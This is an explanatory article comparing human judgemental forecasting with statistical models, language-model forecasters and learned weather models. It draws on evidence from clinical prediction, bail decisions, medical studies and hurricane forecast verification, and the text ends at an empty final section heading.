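# Human and AI forecasting compared: general judgement, narrow models and how they combine

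## Two ways of forecasting and how they are scored

Forecasting is predicting what will happen, or how likely it is to happen. People have always done it by judgement. During the twentieth century they also began to use formulas fitted to past records, and researchers have been comparing the two methods since the 1950s. For decades, in most comparisons, formulas did better on narrow, recurring questions, while people could attempt questions on any subject. Many writers on forecasting concluded that people and machines are complementary, and that combining them should work best.

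Two questions show where the contrast comes from. How many boxes of a certain cereal will one supermarket sell next week? Will the government of a named country fall before the end of June?

The cereal question comes with a file of numbers. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest built on the same kind of file. Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores. Teams received 1,913 days of history, along with prices, promotions and special events, and had to forecast the next 28 days. A fitted model needs little else. The software finds the combination of recent sales, weekday, price and season that would have best predicted past sales, then applies it to the coming days. Many of the sales series contain long runs of zeros, because a store can go days without selling a particular item, and conventional methods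 handle such series badly. One remedy is to fit a single model to many series at once, which forecasters call cross-learning. The model can then learn how a holiday affects sales from thousands of other products, even when one product's own record contains too little data to show the effect.

A store manager can also answer the cereal question, from memory and a glance at the shelf, and may know something that isn't in the file, such as that the road outside will close on Monday. But the manager cannot do this for three thousand products every day.

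There is no such file for the government, or at best a poor one. A person might begin with how often governments of this kind fall within any half-year, and then look at how many seats the coalition can lose and still govern, whether the budget vote comes before the deadline, and who would gain from an early election. Most of this information is in news reports and half-remembered cases from other countries. A fitted model would need a table that records the same facts about every past government and includes enough falls to learn from. Somebody could build that table, but it would have no column for news such as the finance minister's resignation on Tuesday. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that numerical models cannot use news or policy announcements until someone adds a step that turns them into numbers.

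The person's answer is a judgemental forecast, made by weighing evidence without a fixed formula. The cereal figure comes from a statistical model, a rule fitted to past data that turns recorded inputs into a forecast. The term includes even elaborate machine-learning models built for one kind of target.

A narrow question, such as how much cereal will sell or what tomorrow's temperature will be, is one of many similar questions with a long record of past outcomes. A general question, such as whether a government will fall, may concern any subject, is often about a one-off event, and has no ready-made data series. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the example of whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. The line between narrow and general is sometimes blurred. In early 2026, a tournament on the forecasting site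 Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before mid-March, which is a one-off event. The same tournament asked how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, for which there are figures from previous quarters.

To forecast well, a formula needs a long record that also resembles the future. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) explains why records of human affairs often don't. Astronomers and meteorologists know the mechanism they are forecasting, so they can fall back on physics when a pattern shifts. Economists mostly don't know theirs, and much of their data is about something other than the quantity they want. A forecast can also change the outcome. For example, a central bank that foresees rising house prices may raise interest rates, and prices then come in below the forecast.

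### Scoring a probability

Forecasters can be scored only if they give numbers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s, complained at a panel covered by Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that experts retreat to phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. Tournaments therefore require probabilities, and often grade them with the Brier score, which the American weather statistician Glenn Brier proposed in 1950.

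The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Confident mistakes are penalised heavily, so a 99% forecast for an event that does not happen scores about 0.98. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages worse than that over many questions would have done better to answer 50% each time.

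Because the score squares each error, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average. Rounding up to 100% worsens the average score to 0.30, and hedging at 50% worsens it to 0.25.

A forecaster can improve on 0.25 without any insight into the particular question by using the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. In forecasting tournaments the base rate favours No, since most of the changes people ask about do not happen by the deadline. About 70% of questions on the main feed of Metaculus have resolved No, as did 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the site's tournament of early 2026. A forecaster who knew only the main feed's rate and answered 30% to every yes-or-no question in that tournament would have scored about 0.22.

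That lazy forecaster would also have been close to perfectly calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Here 33% of the events happened against a stated 30%, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone who wanted to know which events to prepare for. Tetlock therefore named a second property, resolution, which is the ability to give high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that do not. Most of the difference between 0.22 and a really good score comes from resolution.

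Harford illustrates how good very good forecasters are with scores from ForecastBench, a public test that compares AI and human forecasters. Its index gives 100 for perfect foresight and 50 for always forecasting 50%. The typical superforecaster (a person selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) scores 68.9. Someone would get the same score by assigning a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. This corresponds to a Brier score of just under 0.10, well short of the perfect score of 0.

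These scores mean little without the questions that produced them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the extreme example of a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which is no achievement. A forecaster who scores 0.10 on hard questions may be far better than one who scores 0.05 on easy ones. A clean comparison has to give both forecasters the same questions at the same time, with the same chance to look things up. Many comparisons of people with machines fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Forecasts of quantities, such as cereal sales, need different measures, usually some average of the distance between the forecast and the actual figure, but the same caution applies.

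### The claim that people and models are complementary

The case for combining people and models starts from the different information each can use. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of ways to combine forecasts, argues that when data is scarce, people can draw on similar experiences and unstructured evidence, whereas a statistical model needs direct examples in structured form. When such data is plentiful, the model typically forecasts better. *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) applies the argument to business. Planners have contextual information about their products that the model lacks, and this matters most when an event breaks the historical pattern and its effect can't be estimated from past data. Both works were written before language models could forecast.

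The model's other advantage is consistency, since the same inputs always give the same output, while a person's answer may vary from day to day. The forecasting textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, as summarised in *Judgmental forecasts*, treats this as a reason to start from a statistical method whenever data is available. People also make systematic errors, many of which are listed in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues. They stay too close to the first figure they saw, overreact to news in some settings and underreact in others, see patterns in noise, flatten long-term trends, and put too narrow a range around their forecasts. A statistical model avoids most of these errors, but it typically fails by continuing as before when the world has changed, a change that an attentive person might notice.

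The argument for combining human and model forecasts is that the two go wrong for different reasons and on different occasions. People need little data and can use any kind of evidence, while models use large amounts of data consistently and without fatigue. When one is badly wrong, the other will often partly correct the combined forecast. If that is right, the combination should be more accurate than either alone, even where one of the two is clearly the better forecaster.

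Testing this requires a strict definition of "complementary". Two forecasters are complementary if their combined forecast is more accurate than that of the better forecaster alone. Suppose a manager forecasts sales of 120 boxes, a model forecasts 90, and the store sells 104. The average, 105, is closer than either forecast. But if the manager forecasts 120, the model forecasts 115, and the store sells 100, the average is 117.5. That is closer than the manager's forecast but further off than the model's, so the store would have done better to use the model alone.

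The argument for combining human and model forecasts can fail in several ways. A manager's private information may be real but worth less than the noise that comes with it. People and models may also make the same errors more often than proponents assume, because both rely on past sales, which may not reflect this year's surprises. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, cites survey figures showing that 55.6% of business forecasts combine statistical and judgemental methods, most often by having someone adjust the model's output. This is evidence that firms believe the methods complement each other, but to find out whether the adjusted forecasts are more accurate, researchers need to compare them with the sales that followed.

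Another premise is that only people can use whatever kind of evidence is available. This was obviously true for so long that few authors defended it, but whether it still holds depends on the type of AI.

### Three kinds of AI forecasting

The oldest kind is the statistical model fitted to a single target, such as Walmart's sales or the temperature at an airport. Some of these models are simple formulas, and others are large machine-learning systems. The leading entries in the Walmart contest relied heavily on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision rules. *$t_0$* (2026) describes how analysts fit a new model for each dataset, refit it as conditions change, and tune it by hand each time.

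Time-series foundation models remove much of that labour. Their developers train one neural network on a large and varied collection of data series, and users then apply it to a new series without fitting anything. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares this to a language model continuing a text, with the series' history in place of the text. The performance of these models is still disputed. *$t_0$*, which introduces one of them, states that the best now beat carefully tuned single-target models on public benchmarks. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, cites benchmarks on which they are competitive with tuned models but do not surpass them, and do worse than plain statistical methods on irregular series. Either way, they weaken one argument for human forecasters,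 because having only a few weeks of sales data for a product no longer automatically rules out a machine forecast. Some of these models can account for a promotion or a holiday if someone has coded it as a series, but they all still need numerical input and cannot use a written report of an event such as a minister's resignation.

A language-model forecaster uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually with web search, to give probabilities on general questions. Metaculus calls the ones that enter its tournaments bots, and it runs some deliberately simple bots of its own. These give the language model the question, the exact conditions for a Yes, and a summary of recent news. Following Metaculus's instructions, the model writes down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in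 Yes, and finally a probability. The instructions include a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo. More elaborate bots run several searches at the same time and combine the results of repeated runs.

The language model follows recognisably the same procedure as the person with the question about the government, including the use of a base rate. This makes language-model forecasters hard to place in the old pairing of human judgement and narrow models. They have no fixed formula for governments or elections, and they work from the same news reports as a human forecaster, so the argument that people and machines must err differently does not obviously apply to them. They are also not simply better versions of the older models. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment on purely numerical series in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their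 accuracy unchanged or improved it.

On general questions, however, language-model forecasters roughly matched the best human forecasters in 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten Pros, forecasters whom Metaculus hires on their track record, had beaten a team of ten bots, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Most of the evidence for complementarity predates these results and comes from a time when people did almost all the forecasting on general questions.

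## Predicting patients and offenders from recorded facts

The first careful comparisons of judgement with formulas concerned whether patients would get better and whether prisoners would offend again if released. These questions are narrow because hospitals and prisons deal with thousands of such cases and keep files on them. Yet the professionals who make these predictions often feel that they are judging an individual and that no table could do it for them.

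In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported a test on men paroled from prisons in Illinois. He scored each man on 21 facts, adding a point for each one in the man's favour. Prison psychiatrists, who also judged the men, were slightly better than this tally at identifying those who would succeed on parole but much worse at identifying those who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, whereas the tally produced a prediction for every man.

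The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about twenty comparisons of this kind in the book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a professional's judgemental forecast clinical prediction, and a forecast made by a fixed rule statistical prediction. Meehl wanted to know which method is better at combining facts that have already been collected, so a fair test gives both the same facts. These can be impressions as well as hard measurements. In one early study of shock therapy, the formula used vague impressions of the sort that psychiatrists formed every day, and it still predicted the results far better than the psychiatrists did.

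In almost all the studies, the formula did at least as well as the professionals. By 1965 Meehl could find only one study that favoured the clinician, and another psychologist soon disputed it, according to Dawes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the much larger literature that followed, 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and about equally accurate in many of the others. Clinicians did clearly better in only a few studies. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the share of such studies at no more than 5%, though it depends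 on how big a lead counts as clear.

### Why the formulas did better

One reason is that formulas are consistent. To find out how much consistency helps, psychologists fitted formulas to judges' own predictions. Such a formula copies the weight that a judge seems to give each fact, but applies it without the judge's day-to-day variation. It contains no information about what happened to the people in the files.

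Dawes describes an experiment in which 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten facts about each. On average, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Formulas built to imitate each student's predictions averaged 0.50, and every formula was more accurate than the student it imitated.

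People might become more consistent if they found out how their predictions turned out, but they often don't find out. A clinician may never hear what became of a patient, and an admissions officer sees only how the accepted students do. Some evidence that feedback matters comes from laboratory studies in which members of the public predicted reoffending from short case descriptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, note that participants did fairly well in a study where they were told at once whether each answer was right. Participants in studies without this feedback did considerably worse.

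The remaining explanation is that people give the facts the wrong weights. Suppose one graduate school applicant has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. To choose between them, a person would need to know how much test scores and grades vary and how well each predicts success, and few people know either. Regression, the standard method of fitting a formula, calculates the weights from past records.

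Dawes showed, however, that the weights hardly need fitting. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of students correlated 0.19 with teachers' later ratings, though this figure is shaky because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. A fitted formula using test score, grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted on. Weighting the three facts equally gave 0.48. Equal weights also did slightly better than fitted ones in the Illinois experiment, at 0.60 against 0.57.

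In an invented example of the method, a clinic wants to know which of two discharged patients is more likely to return within a year. It uses their previous admissions, missed appointments, and months in work over the past year. These are in different units, so the clinic first converts each to a distance from the average patient, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely values spread). Being in work makes a return less likely, so the clinic reverses the sign of that figure.

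| | Average patient | Standard deviation | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous admissions | 2 | 1 | 4 → +2 | 2 → 0 |
| Missed appointments | 4 | 2 | 2 → −1 | 7 → +1.5 |
| Months in work | 6 | 3 | 9 → −1 | 3 → +1 |
| Sum | | | 0 | +2.5 |

A is an average case according to the sum, and B is the one to watch, though a doctor may well worry more about A because four admissions are memorable. Counting admissions double would raise A's total only to 2, still below B's. To turn the totals into probabilities, the clinic would look up how often past patients with similar totals came back.

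Equal weights work because most sensible sets of weights rank people in much the same order, provided that each fact counts in the right direction. Fitted weights are better in principle, but in a small sample they partly reflect chance patterns. Dawes's rule of thumb is that they start to predict better than equal weights at around 15 or 20 past cases for each fact in the formula. The weights a person uses may also be roughly right, but much of the person's error comes from changing them from one file to the next.

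People still have to decide which facts matter, such as missed appointments, and record them in usable form. Dawes argues that the whole skill lies in picking the right facts and then adding them up. He cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded a list of features and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula using the coded features did.

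Dawes divides the work between experts, who supply the inputs, and formulas, which combine them. This isn't complementarity in the strict sense, because he thinks the experts' own forecasts then add nothing worth keeping.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. In his example, a formula based on a long record gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone would rightly drop the forecast. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, and they are too rare in the record to estimate their effect. The finance minister's resignation on Tuesday is the same kind of fact.

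The argument is sound, but it covers fewer cases than people tend to think. Suppose a formula is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases. Reversing its answers improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases reversed. Somebody who reversed answers at random would be right in 30% of them. Knowing that someone has a broken leg would easily justify a reversal, but a bad feeling about a patient's manner probably wouldn't.

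Dawes gives several reasons why people see too many "broken legs", or exceptions to a formula. They remember the exceptions, such as the student with unpromising scores who did brilliantly, and forget the many who did as expected. A formula's mistakes can also look stupid in a way that an expert's don't. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although as far as Dawes knew no clinician had ever done better. People also easily overlook who loses out when an exception is made. A department that admits someone with low scores for a special talent turns away someone with higher scores, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Managers who adjust sales forecasts are also tempted to make too many exceptions.

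### Judges and bail

Researchers now test these ideas mainly on American bail hearings. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, and on what conditions. The decision depends largely on a forecast of whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime before the trial.

Comparing judges with a formula is harder here than it was for students' grades, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail, got round much of this problem by using data from a court that assigned cases to judges at random. Some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate what many of the defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. For defendants whom even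 the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

They then trained boosted trees, the technique that later did well in the Walmart contest, to predict misconduct. In simulation, following the model's ranking could cut misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk defendants arrested for something minor, and treated low-risk defendants facing a serious charge as dangerous. The extra people jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of risk, not just from the riskiest defendants. As in Illinois decades earlier, a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges.

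This result comes from a simulated policy and dates from before language models could forecast. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data and drew more cautious conclusions. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct, and found that a model should replace them in the cases where they did. Whether it should replace them everywhere depended on how one values liberty against the risk of misconduct. Courts have generally not adopted models like Kleinberg's. Most of the tools in use are still close to Dawes's sums, with a handful of facts and simple weights. Given a random defendant who went on to misbehave and another who didn't, the common pretrial tools rate the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time.

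*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges in an American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it, using decisions from October 2016 onwards. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

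The good judges seem to have responded to relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release defendants when the case file recorded aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little even though it sounds like a reason to expect flight. Only about six of the 62 judges were in the successful group, so the account of how they did it is tentative. Still, the study is direct evidence that private information can improve on a formula, and that most people who believe they have such information would do better to follow the formula.

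*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with results more favourable to the judge. The judge chose between requiring a cash deposit and releasing the defendant without one. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula based on age and criminal history. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat more often but did not change the rate of wrong decisions. Following the formula in every case would have given worse results than the judge's own decisions, mainly because more people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway would have had to post cash. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, though that model predates the systems that matched the best human forecasters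 in 2026.

The trial differs somewhat from Meehl's comparison because the judge had the whole case, while the formula had a few entries from a record. The recommendation also depends on a cut-off, the level of risk at which the court should require cash bail, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that setting one is a choice about values. A cut-off set too low will lead to needless cash bail even if the formula ranks defendants well. But a court that buys such a tool gets the cut-off along with the ranking, and the two together did not help in Dane County.

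### Recent tests on patients

Medical researchers now repeat Meehl's comparison of clinicians with statistical prediction, using machine-learning models instead of point scores, and the results vary greatly with the outcome being predicted. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), boosted trees scored 79 out of 100 in predicting which very small newborns would fail to grow properly. The clinicians' median score was 52, and the highest was 60.

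*Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (2025) found that psychiatrists and trainees, and a machine-learning model, were all poor at predicting whether patients' symptoms would go into remission. Given one patient who went into remission and one who didn't, the doctors rated the first as more likely to do so 58% of the time, and the model 59%. The doctors and the model both had a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Seeing the model's predictions did not make the doctors better at telling apart the patients who would go into remission and those who wouldn't.

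*Multimodal deep learning model for prediction of prognosis* (2025) compared a model with four doctors on 106 patients with inflammation of the brain or spinal cord. The model predicted the outcome correctly for 89% of patients, while the doctors were right for 67% to 83%. All four doctors improved when they saw the model's answers, but the best still reached only 87%. The published error figures imply that 83 of the 106 patients had the same outcome, so predicting that outcome every time would have been right for 78% of them. Without the model's help, only the senior neurologist did better than that.

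The model in this study also did part of the work that Dawes reserved for people. In the Hodgkin's study, doctors had to look at each biopsy and write down its features before a formula could use them, whereas this network worked directly from brain scans. Its gain came from combining the scans with clinical records. A version that used only scans was right for 78% of patients, no better than the constant answer, and one that used only the records was right for 76%.

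## Weather and hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting has nearly all the conditions that help machines predict well and that are missing when a doctor or a judge predicts what will happen to one person. Forecasting tomorrow's temperature at an airport is a narrow task that repeats every day, and the result is known within 24 hours. Satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations measure the atmosphere day and night. The equations that govern it have been known for more than a century. Forecasts also don't affect the weather.

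Meteorologists knew the physics of the atmosphere, so they could simulate the weather long before anyone could learn to predict it from data. A simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes, starts each one with an estimate of its current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, and solves the equations to find the values a few minutes later. It repeats this calculation until it reaches the date of the forecast. Small errors in the starting values grow along the way, so weather services run the simulation many times from slightly different starting values, which requires a supercomputer. Forecasters call this set of runs an ensemble. If 30 of 50 runs produce rain in Leeds on Thursday, the chance of rain is roughly 60%.

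### How a learned weather model works

A learned weather model starts from the same kind of estimate of the current weather, but uses a neural network instead of the equations. Its developers need a complete history of the weather to train it, and old observations have gaps, such as the hourly winds over the middle of the Pacific in 1985. They therefore use a reanalysis, which fills the gaps by combining decades of observations with a physics simulation. The network receives the reconstructed weather at one moment and estimates the weather some hours later. The training software compares this estimate with the reanalysis for that later time, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process from another moment.

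The operator gives the trained network today's weather, and it predicts the weather in, say, 12 hours. The software feeds that prediction back in to get the weather in 24 hours, and thirty such steps reach 15 days ahead. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a test of three learned models on tropical cyclones, uses a grid of 721 by 1,440 points, so at each step one network predicts the weather at more than a million points around the globe. A forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026).

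GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, worked in six-hour steps and produced a single forecast. Its developers trained it to minimise squared error, which makes models of this type smooth away extremes. If tomorrow's high will be either 30°C or 40°C, with equal probability, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35°C, a temperature that won't occur.

GenCast, which followed in 2024, avoids the problem by generating many forecasts. It starts with random noise and refines it into a plausible weather map for 12 hours ahead, and different noise gives a different map. In the example, about half of its runs should show 30°C and half 40°C. Google DeepMind trained its next ensemble model, WeatherNext 2, on a score for the whole range of forecasts. This score applies the Brier score to the forecast probability that the temperature will be no higher than a given value,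 then adds up the results for every possible value.

Such models are now in everyday use. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the open release of WeatherNext 2 in August and said the model can give up to an extra day of warning before a cyclone. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* describes the company's current model, which produces a new global forecast every hour. Physics is still needed. A physics simulation helped to produce the reanalysis, and Wessel and colleagues note that most learned models still take their starting point from a physics-based system.

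### Weather without precedent

One would expect a model trained only on past weather to struggle with unprecedented weather. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that these models rely on patterns in past weather, not on physics. A heatwave hotter than any on record might then be a "broken leg" that the model couldn't account for.

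A global test from 2026 found that learned models underestimated both how often record heat would occur and how hot it would get, and that physics simulations did better. Wessel and colleagues consider the comparison unfair. The learned models mostly gave one smoothed forecast, whereas the physics forecast was a single unsmoothed run, which may land too high or too low. If the test then scores only the days when a record fell, a forecast that tends to run too hot will look good, because its false alarms on other days don't count against it.

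Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles with ensembles instead, using temperatures over land throughout 2022. They defined a record as a temperature above the highest in the reanalysis for the same place, month and hour of the day from 1979 to 2017. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for whether a record would be broken was 24% better than that of the physics ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and GenCast's was 21% better. Many meteorologists regard the centre's simulation as the world's best. Depending on the lead time, between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Every physics run from three and a half days earlier underpredicted London's temperature on 19 July 2022, the day Britain first recorded 40°C.

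Part of the problem was a bias that can be corrected statistically, and most weather services correct it before publishing. After correction, the physics ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of the records in this way, but it predicted too many. Records occurred 72% as often as it forecast, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2.

This is good evidence on heat, but it covers only one year. Local records are also a fairly mild test of how the network handles new conditions. Forty degrees was new to London, but the network had also learned from data for Seville, where it had happened before. Conditions that had never occurred anywhere in the training data would be a harder test.

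### What forecasters added to the computer's output

Meteorologists were debating whether people could still improve on computer forecasts well before learned models arrived. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues examined the record of the US government forecasters they worked with. For rain they used the threat score, which is the number of places where forecasters correctly predicted at least an inch in a day, divided by the number of places where that much either fell or was forecast. The score leaves out places where forecasters correctly predicted less than an inch.

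Over two decades, the forecasters' scores for next-day forecasts were 20% to 40% higher than those of the two main American models. Between 2008 and 2012, they were 5% to 15% higher than those of the European Centre's model. At its usual rate of improvement, one of the American models, the Global Forecast System (GFS), would have needed about 13 years to catch up with the forecasters. But the forecasters relied heavily on these models, and their yearly scores rose along with the models' scores, with correlations of about 0.9.

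In 2012, forecasters could not beat a program that blended many simulations and corrected the simulations' usual errors, even on days with three inches of rain. The program also finished about an hour before they did. Earlier comparisons had measured people against raw simulations, so some of the apparent human insight was a correction that a program could also make.

The forecasters did better on temperature. For days three to seven, they started from a statistically corrected version of the American simulation and changed it where they saw reason to. Their frequent small changes made the forecast about 5% more accurate, and their rare changes of at least 8°F (4.4°C) made it about 15% more accurate. Unlike most of the judges who overruled an algorithm, these forecasters could often tell when the corrected simulation was badly wrong. They also found out within days whether they had been right.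 Even so, a corrected version of the European ensemble was more accurate than they were at five to seven days.

The National Weather Service has since automated much of its routine forecasting work. By 2024 it was regularly using an automated blend of models for forecasts three or more days ahead, according to *An Update on Recent Development with the National Blend of Models* (Levine, Rudack and colleagues, 2024). The agency wanted staff to spend less time producing forecasts and more time explaining hazards.

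### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

People still write the official hurricane forecasts. Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of each storm's centre and the strength of its winds at intervals up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare these forecasts with each storm's reconstructed path. They score the models on the same storms at the same times, so the results are one of the cleanest comparisons of people and machines in any field.

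Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the official Atlantic track forecasts of 2024 set accuracy records at every lead time. The centre did not use AI models in live operations until 2025, the season covered by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. The table gives average track errors from that season in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The corrected consensus combines several models according to their past accuracy and adjusts for their usual errors.

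| 2025 season | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic: official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic: Google DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic: corrected consensus | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| Atlantic: European physics model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| Atlantic: GFS | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
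| Atlantic: number of forecasts | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific: official forecast | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific: Google DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Eastern Pacific: corrected consensus | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
| Eastern Pacific: number of forecasts | 157 | 116 | 87 | 66 | 49 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that the DeepMind model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecast at the shorter lead times. That seems to understate the difference, since the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller from one to three days ahead. The two were about equally accurate at four and five days. In the eastern Pacific, they were equally accurate at one day, but the model was more accurate after that, with errors 27% smaller at four days.

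The figures for the longest lead times are uncertain. The 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic come from at most 11 storms, because the DeepMind model was not available for the first two of the season's 13. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to miss in the same direction, so the 59 forecasts are not independent tests.

The official forecast used the DeepMind model as one of its inputs, so this was not a contest of people against a machine. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that forecasters began using AI models during the season as guidance for official forecasts. The table shows errors for a version of the model's output adjusted to be ready before the forecasters' deadline, although in practice output from some AI models did not always arrive on time. In forecasting track, the combination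 of people and models was less accurate than one of its inputs, so it fails the strict test of complementarity. But the model was new, and nobody could know in advance that it would be the best of more than a dozen.

Hogsett also says that the official forecast beats any individual model over many storms. For Atlantic tracks from 2023 to 2025, it did beat the older models, the best of which, the European one, was about 5% less skilful. It did not beat the DeepMind model in the one season for which the centre has published that model's results.

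The forecasters did better on storm strength. In the Atlantic, their average error in wind speed was within about 1.5 knots of the DeepMind model's at every lead time. In the eastern Pacific they were more accurate throughout, with an average error at three days of 10.5 knots against the model's 12.9. They have also been better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues measure this with the same ratio as the threat score for rain, but over 2023 to 2025, mostly before the DeepMind model.

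*Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) tested a learned model that took in forecasters' written discussions as well as numerical data. Over 1,078 forecasts of 64 storms, the model's average error a day ahead was 8.97 knots, compared with 7.69 knots for the official forecast.

The centre usually publishes its verification the following spring, so the figures for 2026 are provisional. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports calculations by Franklin that cover the Atlantic and much of the Pacific up to 6 September. The DeepMind model's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, and the two were level on intensity. Lowry gives no sample sizes. The Atlantic can't have contributed much, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms there all season, one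 of which became a hurricane.

That hurricane, Isaias, came in October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. One storm is weak evidence, but the models ranked the same in a second season, so the 2025 result is unlikely to be luck.

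### What forecasters still do

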